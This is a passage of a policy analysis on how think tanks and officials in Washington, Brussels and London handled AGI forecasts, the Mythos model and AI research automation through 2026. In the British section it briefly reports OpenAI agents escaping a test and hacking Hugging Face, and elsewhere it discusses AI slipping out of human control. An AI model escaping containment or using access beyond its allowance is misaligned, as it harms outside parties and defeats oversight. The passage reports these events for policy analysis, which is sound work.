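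Sacks argued that "doomers" had expected the leading AI model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind. He said that instead the best models scored about the same, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths, while people still had to set the models' goals and check their work. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself" and described five American companies in close competition as a "Goldilocks" situation, though he allowed that this could change.

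His observations were fair evidence that no company had started a runaway by the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about later years, since even *AI 2027* did not predict one before 2027. They also had no bearing on whether an individual model could be dangerous, because five companies with similar models could all have models that are good at hacking.

Sacks, like the AI Now Institute, regarded AGI claims as hype, but he wanted the government to leave the companies alone. AI Now instead complained that the Biden and Trump administrations had both acted as "chief enabler" of the companies' race to AGI. The sceptical framing therefore reached the White House, but without the restraints on companies that AI Now had called for.

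In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Officials who agreed with him had a reason to discount anything the company told them about its next model.

### Mythos reaches the White House

Officials knew about that model, Claude Mythos, by February 2026, according to an official cited in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic announced the model in early April but gave access only to selected companies, because Mythos had found serious flaws in nearly every operating system.

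That month Vance held a call with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says a White House briefing had helped to alarm him but doesn't say who gave it. Vance told the executives that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, that local governments weren't equipped to cope, and that "we all need to work together on this."

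Reports differ on the date of the call. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), relaying CNBC, describes a call a week before the model's release. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places Vance's call in the same week as news that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, which must have been after the release. There may have been two calls. If a call did take place a week before the release, Vance was acting on private information before the public had heard much about the model.

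The administration then moved quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks. The White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access and began drafting an executive order on reviewing new models. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine models before release. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, said future AI systems should be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

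Officials could support the tests without believing in AGI. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, observed that officials justified the tests by citing immediate threats to national security and said much less about existential danger.

### Had the think tanks prepared the response?

Officials could build on earlier policy work. CAISI had begun as President Biden's AI Safety Institute and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The draft order extended that testing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) noted that the order also resembled a "kick the tires" period, which Frazier and Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had proposed in Lawfare. Without the agency or the proposal, officials could hardly have had an order ready to sign by late May.

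But the government was not ready for Mythos itself. Officials had about two months' notice and still had to improvise. Ball told The Hill (2026) that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". Axios reported that two weeks after the announcement, CISA, the country's main civilian cyber defence agency, still had no access to Mythos, although some other agencies were using it. Congress had set aside up to $10 million to expand CAISI, but the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered the agency underfunded. Players in RAND's exercises had repeatedly asked for an independent way to test a company's claims and for plans written in advance.

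Think tanks also seem to have had little to do with raising the alarm. Ramkumar and colleagues describe conversations between officials, technology executives and bankers, and quote policy advocates only for their reactions, such as Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the change "a promising step in the right direction". Anthropic itself briefed chief information officers from federal agencies on the threat in May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

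Comparing three periods helps to separate the warnings from the demonstration.

| Period | Think-tank warnings | Comparable demonstration of hacking | Federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, 2023 | Yes | No | Compulsory reporting on the largest models |
| Trump, January 2025 to March 2026 | Yes | No | Revoked Biden's order and opposed state AI laws |
| Trump, from April 2026 | Yes | Yes, Mythos | Moved towards voluntary testing before release |

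The demonstration can explain why Trump's policy changed in April, but the warnings can't, because they continued throughout. Biden's case shows that a more receptive administration would act without a demonstration, which is evidence for the political explanation too.

The evidence doesn't include a case in which officials saw a demonstration without having heard any warnings. Without earlier warnings, officials might have taken Anthropic's account of Mythos for an advertisement. Vance had read *AI 2027* a year earlier and said that it worried him, so he may have been quicker than others to believe the briefing. The best reading is that Mythos determined when the White House acted, and earlier policy work influenced what it tried to do. It is only a guess that the warnings also made officials easier to convince. Briefing papers that cited an institute would support that guess, as would evidence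 that officials who had played in an AGI exercise reacted sooner than their colleagues.

Most officials learned about Mythos from briefings, which are less direct than a demonstration. The government later had its own results, which officials could accept without trusting Anthropic. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that this was an authorised test, which Warner mentioned to argue for faster testing of new models.

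### A call from Sacks

The White House planned to hold the signing ceremony on 21 May. Under the draft order, companies could choose to give the government access to a new model up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

Sacks, who by then had left his post for a seat on a presidential advisory council, had phoned the President that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An Axios source called the order "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

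Sacks's access to Trump better explains the cancellation on 21 May than Mythos's capabilities do, since those had not changed from the day before. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compared the draft with the version Trump signed twelve days later. The signed version shortened the early access period to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations.

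Other evidence suggests that messengers mattered. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, was not usually involved in AI policy, but she listened when Bessent described what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and she helped reopen talks with Anthropic. Sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Bessent as a "sober actor" whom the private sector trusted. Anthropic had been giving similar warnings for weeks, but in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the two sides "speak in different languages". In June, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, citing the Wall Street Journal, traced the controls to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White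 House.

Most of these accounts come from anonymous officials, who may want to credit an ally or blame a rival. Trust may also depend on the message. Sacks was talking to a President who, according to one source, "just hates regulation", so even a trusted adviser who called to ask for stricter rules might have got nowhere.

Support for AI regulation didn't follow party lines either. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged him to require testing of advanced models. Either decision could have pleased part of Trump's coalition.

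Competition with China explains even less about the outcome. Trump cited it as a reason to stop the order. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael, wanted tighter control because they feared that China would get hold of American AI, according to The Daily Beast's summary of reporting by Politico. The White House also said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. If competition with China can justify both more oversight and less, a proposal that fits that concern may get officials' attention, but the fit won't predict whether they adopt it.

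The agency explanation fits the testing provisions, which built on CAISI's existing agreements. It doesn't explain why another part of the May draft put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology normally lead such work, and an industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that Treasury Secretary Bessent's influence might be the reason.

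### What national security practitioners believe

These accounts concern a few people close to the President. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed a wider group for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026. IST sent 350 invitations, mainly through professional networks, and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents answered more than 70 questions on AI timelines, risks, warfare and policy, and could take optional sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

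The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. It has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Response |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |
| When will superintelligence-like systems follow? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
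| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Will there be reliable warning signs of AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| What are the top three AI threats to the US? | 72% included misuse by adversaries |
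| How will AI affect the risk of US–China escalation? | 54% said increase it, 7% reduce it |
| Should policy favour speed or safety? | 38% balanced, 32% safety, 29% speed |

The survey used a demanding definition of an AGI-like system, one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Many of these practitioners therefore expect a great deal from AI within about six years, even though no official text names a year. This suggests that officials can omit dates from documents for reasons other than thinking AGI is far off. Others in the sample disliked the concept of AGI itself. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and some suspected companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment.

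Respondents broadly agreed that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI and can't check what vendors tell it. One complained, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." If the respondents are right, a company's briefing can strongly influence officials because they have nothing to compare it with.

IST's results can't show what officials in general think, because more than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI important may be over-represented. The survey also can't show how Mythos affected anyone's views, because it opened after the model was announced and had no earlier round. Several respondents did say their timelines had shortened in recent months. The researchers noted that the group's dates were close to professional forecasters' and took this as a sign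 that different communities had noticed the same leap in capability, but respondents may simply have read the forecasts.

IST reported that 61 per cent put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That percentage is based on the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, so it represents 34 people, or 31 per cent of the full sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, and could still have thought the risk acceptable if, for example, they put it at 2 per cent and their limit at 4 per cent. Only 25 of the 56 clearly put the risk above their limit, by choosing a higher range for it.

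IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), also said that 33 per cent of respondents "expected" AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33 per cent is the median probability respondents gave for this. At least half of them therefore gave a probability of 33 per cent or less, which they could do without expecting it to happen.

### Why races and contingencies travelled further

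Officials can plan for a contingency without making a prediction, so planning is safe for their careers. The first steps, such as an exercise, a committee or a testing agreement, are usually cheap. Contingency planning also lets officials change policy without admitting a mistake. The White House, for example, could treat Mythos as a cybersecurity emergency without withdrawing what Sacks had said about AGI. Sacks said on his podcast that Mythos was not an existential threat as long as people used such tools to strengthen their defences.

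The race framing had the advantage of being familiar to officials. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI* pointed out that Trump hadn't campaigned on AI and had no ready-made message about it, so the White House and many Democrats presented it as the space race of a new Cold War. An institute that wrote about competition with China was using terms its readers already accepted. The framing also didn't commit anyone to a particular policy, so people who disagreed about regulation could all adopt it.

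A dated forecast is easier to attack. Sacks used the lack of a visible take-off in 2025 to dismiss the whole argument. When the *AI 2027* team moved its dates back, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced that "the AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed." His impression was that the White House was influenced by podcasts that had covered the scenario uncritically. If he was right, something other than a lack of exposure kept the scenario's date out of policy.

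Advice to ignore AGI was little help to an official who had just heard that a model could break into a hospital's computers. But the May draft matched the sceptics' practical advice more closely than their framing. Most of it was about strengthening the government's own networks, hiring cybersecurity staff and fixing software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended this kind of resilience for a world in which AI is a normal technology. Mythos led the White House to these measures, and nothing in the order's history shows that their essay influenced it.

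All of this fits the record, but the evidence is only correlational. Contingency plans tend to cost little and be voluntary, while the people who publish early dates often ask for treaties or compulsory limits. Officials may have chosen the smaller request with little regard for how an institute framed it. An institute could test this by sending congressional offices the same modest proposal with one of three opening paragraphs, assigned at random. In the opening, the institute would give a date for AGI, describe a contingency or warn about China. It could then compare how many offices asked for a meeting after receiving each version.

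## How do British and European think tanks present AGI to their governments?

American officials mostly kept forecasts of when AGI would arrive out of their strategies and laws, but Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), included one in a speech. At a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025, she said that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that now "we expect this to happen already next year".

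### Where von der Leyen's date came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request for the sources behind the European Commission president's comments on AI. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reported that the Commission eventually disclosed them. They were statements by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whose companies sell AI, and Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, which sells the chips it runs on. The companies' timeline had reached the Commission without help from a think tank.

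Two months earlier, Anthropic had told the White House that powerful AI "could" emerge that soon, but von der Leyen made her claim without that hedge. Her claim was also too vague to check, because she didn't say what would count as approaching human reasoning. Some readers made it more definite, including the Lifeboat Foundation, whose headline *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* changed "approach" to "human-level".

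Von der Leyen seems to have mentioned AI to argue for a more flexible EU budget, which is planned seven years at a time. She went on to say it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle, so the budget would need to respond fast. Uncertainty alone is a good reason to leave some of the money uncommitted, so she could have made the same argument without a date.

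On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). In their letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they dismissed her sources as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They wanted the Commission to seek impartial scientific evidence instead.

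A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson's explanation: "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios". This uncertainty-first framing is sensible, but von der Leyen's statement, "we expect this to happen already next year", was a forecast, and the spokesperson defended a more careful claim than hers.

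The scientists were right about the sources, but they asked for too much when they contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", since nobody can prove a forecast in advance. The Commission could reasonably have consulted forecasters who didn't sell AI and reported the range of their forecasts.

### Institutes that reject the premise

Some of the letter's supporters want officials to stop discussing AGI altogether. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, told policymakers to abandon "unscientific discourse" about AGI and superintelligence. They reported that more than 200 scholars had by then signed the letter.

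They showed that the speech was one of several such statements. In its AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission expects the next generation of leading models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". A new generation usually takes a year or two, so the plan comes closer to endorsing a short timeline than any American strategy or law. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had gone further and said that machines already surpass people in intelligence. He was speaking about making Europe less dependent on foreign technology, yet he endorsed the views of Huang, an American chip executive.

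Shrishak and Birhane also described the consequences of these beliefs. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48 per cent of the electricity around Dublin in 2023. These are good reasons to examine each new data centre carefully, but they would apply even if AGI were certain to arrive in 2028. Shrishak and Birhane also cited the Commission's own chatbot project, which costs about €7 million over three years. Officials could want a chatbot without believing in AGI, so this spending is weak evidence of what belief in short timelines costs.

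Their essay explains why executives are poor sources but gives no evidence that AGI is far off. The technical and economic arguments for that view come mostly from American institutes and researchers.

### RAND's case for a European plan

A month after the letter, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a much longer argument for taking AGI seriously. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The report calls it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

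Their introduction quotes von der Leyen's forecast as a sign that senior policymakers now discuss human-level AI openly, not as evidence for a date. It doesn't mention where she got the forecast, so a reader could easily take the quotation as independent support for what company executives had said.

To estimate the date, they reviewed about 300 publications and combined two kinds of evidence. One was a set of existing forecasts, including a 2023 Epoch AI review that averaged predictions of AGI or of AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

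| Type of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative models | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Judgments by experts and forecasters | 25% | 57% | 88% |

If the chance of AGI arriving between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly, the 2030s get about 10 per cent in the models and 16 per cent in the judgments, so neither row makes the 2030s the obvious decade to expect AGI. The forecasters who relied on judgment thought AGI more likely to arrive before 2030 than in the following decade. The averages are old, and Negele and colleagues also cite newer forecasts with earlier dates, such as a Metaculus median of 2031. They say they don't claim AGI is likely by any particular year. An official who repeats "2030 to 2040" as the experts' best estimate would overstate Negele and colleagues' support for that window.

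The other kind of evidence concerned the inputs to AI: computing power, algorithms and data. The computing used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months. Together these give yearly growth in effective compute of

$$5 \times 2^{12/8} \approx 14,$$

which Negele and colleagues round to 15. Aschenbrenner's trend rates had implied a factor of ten.

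They then looked for obstacles that might stop this growth. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts of power by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity, but companies were reviving nuclear plants and running mobile gas generators. Developers had used most of the good text on the internet, but models could now learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Investors might lose patience, which could slow data centre construction. Negele and colleagues concluded that none of these obstacles was clearly large enough to prevent AGI.

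A lack of obstacles to growth doesn't show that growth will lead to AGI. Negele and colleagues acknowledge that models had reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics olympiad but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business, and that a system trained to do American tax returns might be of little use to a taxpayer in Europe. They also don't dismiss the argument that AGI may require several new ideas.

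They also cite the *AI 2027* team's forecast of chip supply and, separately, the dates forecast by a group called Samotsvety. Eli Lifland co-founded Samotsvety and co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the two sources are not fully independent.

### Is Europe ready?

Negele and colleagues argue that AGI is plausible, then treat it as a working scenario and ask whether Europe could cope. They examine how well governments understand AI progress, how strong Europe's position in the industry is, and whether its plans fit together.

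Britain does best on the first. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, started with £100 million (about €113 million) and could pay staff outside normal civil service scales. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million to cover a much larger population, and has had more trouble hiring technical staff. The Office has legal powers over AI companies that the British institute lacks, but no role in defence or national security, which EU countries keep for themselves. France had grouped several existing bodies into a national institute, while Germany had no equivalent. Negele and colleagues think Europe could close this gap fairly easily, because it already has the experts and mainly needs the political will to hire them.

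Europe's industrial weakness would be harder to fix. The EU had nearly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75 per cent for the United States and 14 per cent for China. Its leading developer, the French company Mistral, was six to 12 months behind the best models. Tripling the EU's data centres would not necessarily raise its share, because the United States may also triple its capacity between 2023 and 2027.

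How much a lag of six to 12 months matters depends on the long-disputed question of how fast AI will advance and spread. Europe may never catch up if automated AI research soon lets the leading companies pull away. But if organisations take decades to adopt AI, Europe could lose little by buying last year's models, provided someone will sell them. Negele and colleagues lean towards the first view, and warn that Europe might have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic decline.

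Negele and colleagues make only one formal recommendation, which is that the Commission president request an "AGI Preparedness Report". The model is the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and central banker, which shaped the debate in Brussels. A lead author with both technical credibility and high political standing would choose a small expert team, write independently, and finish within about six months. The author would then present the results to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable.

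The 102-page report's call for a second report is reasonable, because a politician of Draghi's standing might get 27 governments to discuss the same plan, which a think tank can't do. The second report would also cost little, and most of its questions would still be worth answering if AGI came in 2045. The proposal works less well on the shortest timelines, because six months of writing followed by EU negotiations could use up most of the time left.

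### Which futures did the scenarios leave out?

The Centre for Future Generations wrote scenarios to help policymakers think about advanced AI. It says it began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement. These questions allow $2^9 = 512$ combinations of answers. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. The British government used the same general method for its scenarios of AI in 2030.

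The team's choices about which futures to remove affect what officials learn. It discarded those in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy before AI research is automated, because it thought governments would be unlikely to make AI a security priority without the rapid gains from automation. Yet the US-China commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, well before anyone had automated AI research.

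The team also left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. It considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think these futures unlikely. An official who read only the finished scenarios might conclude that open models always lead to disaster. That would be unfortunate in Europe, where Mistral has built much of its reputation on open models.

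The team also exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team and met regularly with other groups writing AI scenarios. These exchanges probably caught errors, but they also mean similar scenarios from these groups aren't fully independent.

### Burnham's warning

In Britain, the most important recent advice came from the government's own AI Security Institute, which sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders knew of no method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, and had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

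The next day Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He called this a "dangerous tipping point", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and said nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He didn't mention AGI or give a date in the published remarks, so officials have no specific year to dispute. But he did convey urgency. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months".

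Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

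Andy Burnham had been preparing the diplomacy for months. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

The institute's warning about safety methods rests partly on its own expertise, since its staff test models. But even with one of the world's best testing bodies, the government still depends largely on the companies for evidence that AI is taking over AI research. According to the letter, for example, OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. That shows how heavily OpenAI uses the agents, but not how much they discover. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before his appearance.

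Three British think tanks had proposed or examined parts of this programme years earlier. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, called for a national laboratory, to be called Sentinel, to research and test safe AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which studies extreme risks, argued in 2024 that Britain needed a proper system for reporting AI incidents, so that ministers wouldn't learn about new harms from the news. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, warned the same year that testing a model was not enough to show that products built on it were safe.

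These proposals suit different views of whether government should build its own expertise, prepare for emergencies, or regulate how companies use AI. None depends on a predicted date for AGI. The first three guardrails address similar topics, but other groups and officials had also discussed all of these ideas, so the overlap is evidence only of a shared vocabulary.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's point poses the biggest problem for Burnham's plan. If tests can't establish safety, and the government's own testers say that no known method can ensure it, then letting independent experts check developers won't be enough to keep people in control. An agreement would also have to specify what a developer must do when the experts find a problem. Burnham has asked the AI Security Institute to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could include some of those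 requirements.

### Will asking be enough?

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had raised a similar problem in September. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, she asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked about Matt Clifford. He had advised a prime minister on AI and was chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, when Anthropic appointed him to a global lobbying role. He intended to keep both jobs, which Onwurah called "a clear conflict of interest". The United States has had a similar argument about people who move between AI companies and government.

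In November Burnham again "asked" companies to be transparent. His compulsory measures were about cybersecurity, and came shortly after someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, probably with the help of AI tools. A bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The White House had made a similar choice after Mythos. Both governments used a demonstrated danger to justify spending that would be useful whether or not AI soon improves itself.

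### How the debate differs from Washington's

American officials usually explain their AI policy as a way to stay ahead of China. British and EU officials can't realistically expect to lead in AI, so they worry more about who will control the AI they depend on.

| | Washington | London | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common argument for action | Stay ahead of China | Help to make AI as well as use it; keep people in control | Depend less on foreign technology |
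| Main testing body | CAISI | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
| Main power over developers | Voluntary testing, with export controls in reserve | Voluntary testing | Binding rules for general-purpose models |
| Official language on AGI | Named in a defence law, with no year | Burnham warned of self-improving AI, with no year | The next generation of models should bring a leap towards AGI |

The dependence became obvious in 2026. In May, OpenAI said it would let the Commission examine GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). In June, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission saw the controls as further proof that Europe needed technological sovereignty, and that it objected to emergency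 measures that discriminated against partners.

These events gave European think tanks a stronger argument than any forecast. An official who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2040 can still see that Washington may cut off access to a model that European companies rely on. But sovereignty is expensive, and governments can use the term to justify buying more American equipment. The British government says it wants the country to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker", yet it has pursued this partly through a £31 billion investment partnership with American cloud, AI and chip companies.

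The EU also differs in having the AI Act, which regulates "general-purpose AI models". These models must perform a wide range of tasks competently but need not match people at them, so the Commission can require information from a developer without deciding whether AGI is near. Institutes such as RAND and IFP recommend this kind of rule when they advise officials to rely on thresholds instead of dates.

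Mythos exposed a weakness in that approach. The Commission can evaluate only models already on the market, and Anthropic at first held Mythos back from general release. A company that automated its research would have even more reason to keep its best model for internal use. On the timelines that most worry RAND and the AI Security Institute, the important systems might exist for months before the Commission had the legal right to test them.

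## How have the think tanks' judgments held up?

Most of the AGI dates that reached officials have not arrived, so nobody can judge their accuracy yet. But the think tanks also told officials how fast AI was improving, what it still could not do and which signs should prompt a change of plan. Some of those claims can be checked against events up to December 2026.

In March, Sarma and colleagues at RAND proposed two triggers for reassessment, which are among the most testable of the think tanks' judgments: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Eight months later, the first looked close to being met, and the second may already have been met at one company.

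### Could AI finish a project lasting several weeks?

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. To reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, the models still need

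$$\log_2(80/27) \approx 1.6$$

doublings, which would take until about May 2027. METR's December 2025 results had pointed to April 2027 if horizons doubled every four months and April 2028 if they doubled every seven. The faster rate has fitted better so far, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

Even METR's staff found the pace hard to judge during the year. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the best model's horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. But the November figure is close to her original guess. The March estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

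The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent however he treated the human timings. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, still short of 80. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

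RAND's wording causes a bigger problem than these errors. Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI must "demonstrate the capacity" to complete such projects, but didn't say how often it must succeed. A model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks can probably complete a few 80-hour ones, so read literally, the trigger may already have been met. OpenAI made a similar claim about capacity in September, when its first *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, by OpenAI's own estimate, its agents failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

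An official deciding how far to rely on AI would want a higher success rate, and the horizon is much shorter at higher rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the companies' internal data with an extrapolation of METR's results, both at 80 per cent success. He reports that the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

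Part of the gap comes from METR's tasks. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that they are "cleaner" than real paid work, which usually involves other people and has no automatic score. But Naam's comparison may underrate the agents, because researchers sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of the assigned tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80 per cent. Anthropic may also be well ahead of both companies, and it has published less of this data.

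### Has AI automated half of AI research?

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. That is four points below the figure in RAND's trigger, but the two measures may not be directly comparable.

But the 46 per cent covers only work that researchers chose to hand over. If they had handed over 60 per cent of their tasks, for example, the agents would have completed about 28 per cent of the total. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities,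 a task that might take few hours but matter more than any other part of the work.

Google's figures depend even more on what one counts. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on that model, states that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, so by that measure AI had passed 50 per cent. But about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Counting only changes that didn't, AI had automated about 12 per cent. Google also found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Argon scored above the company's earlier trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

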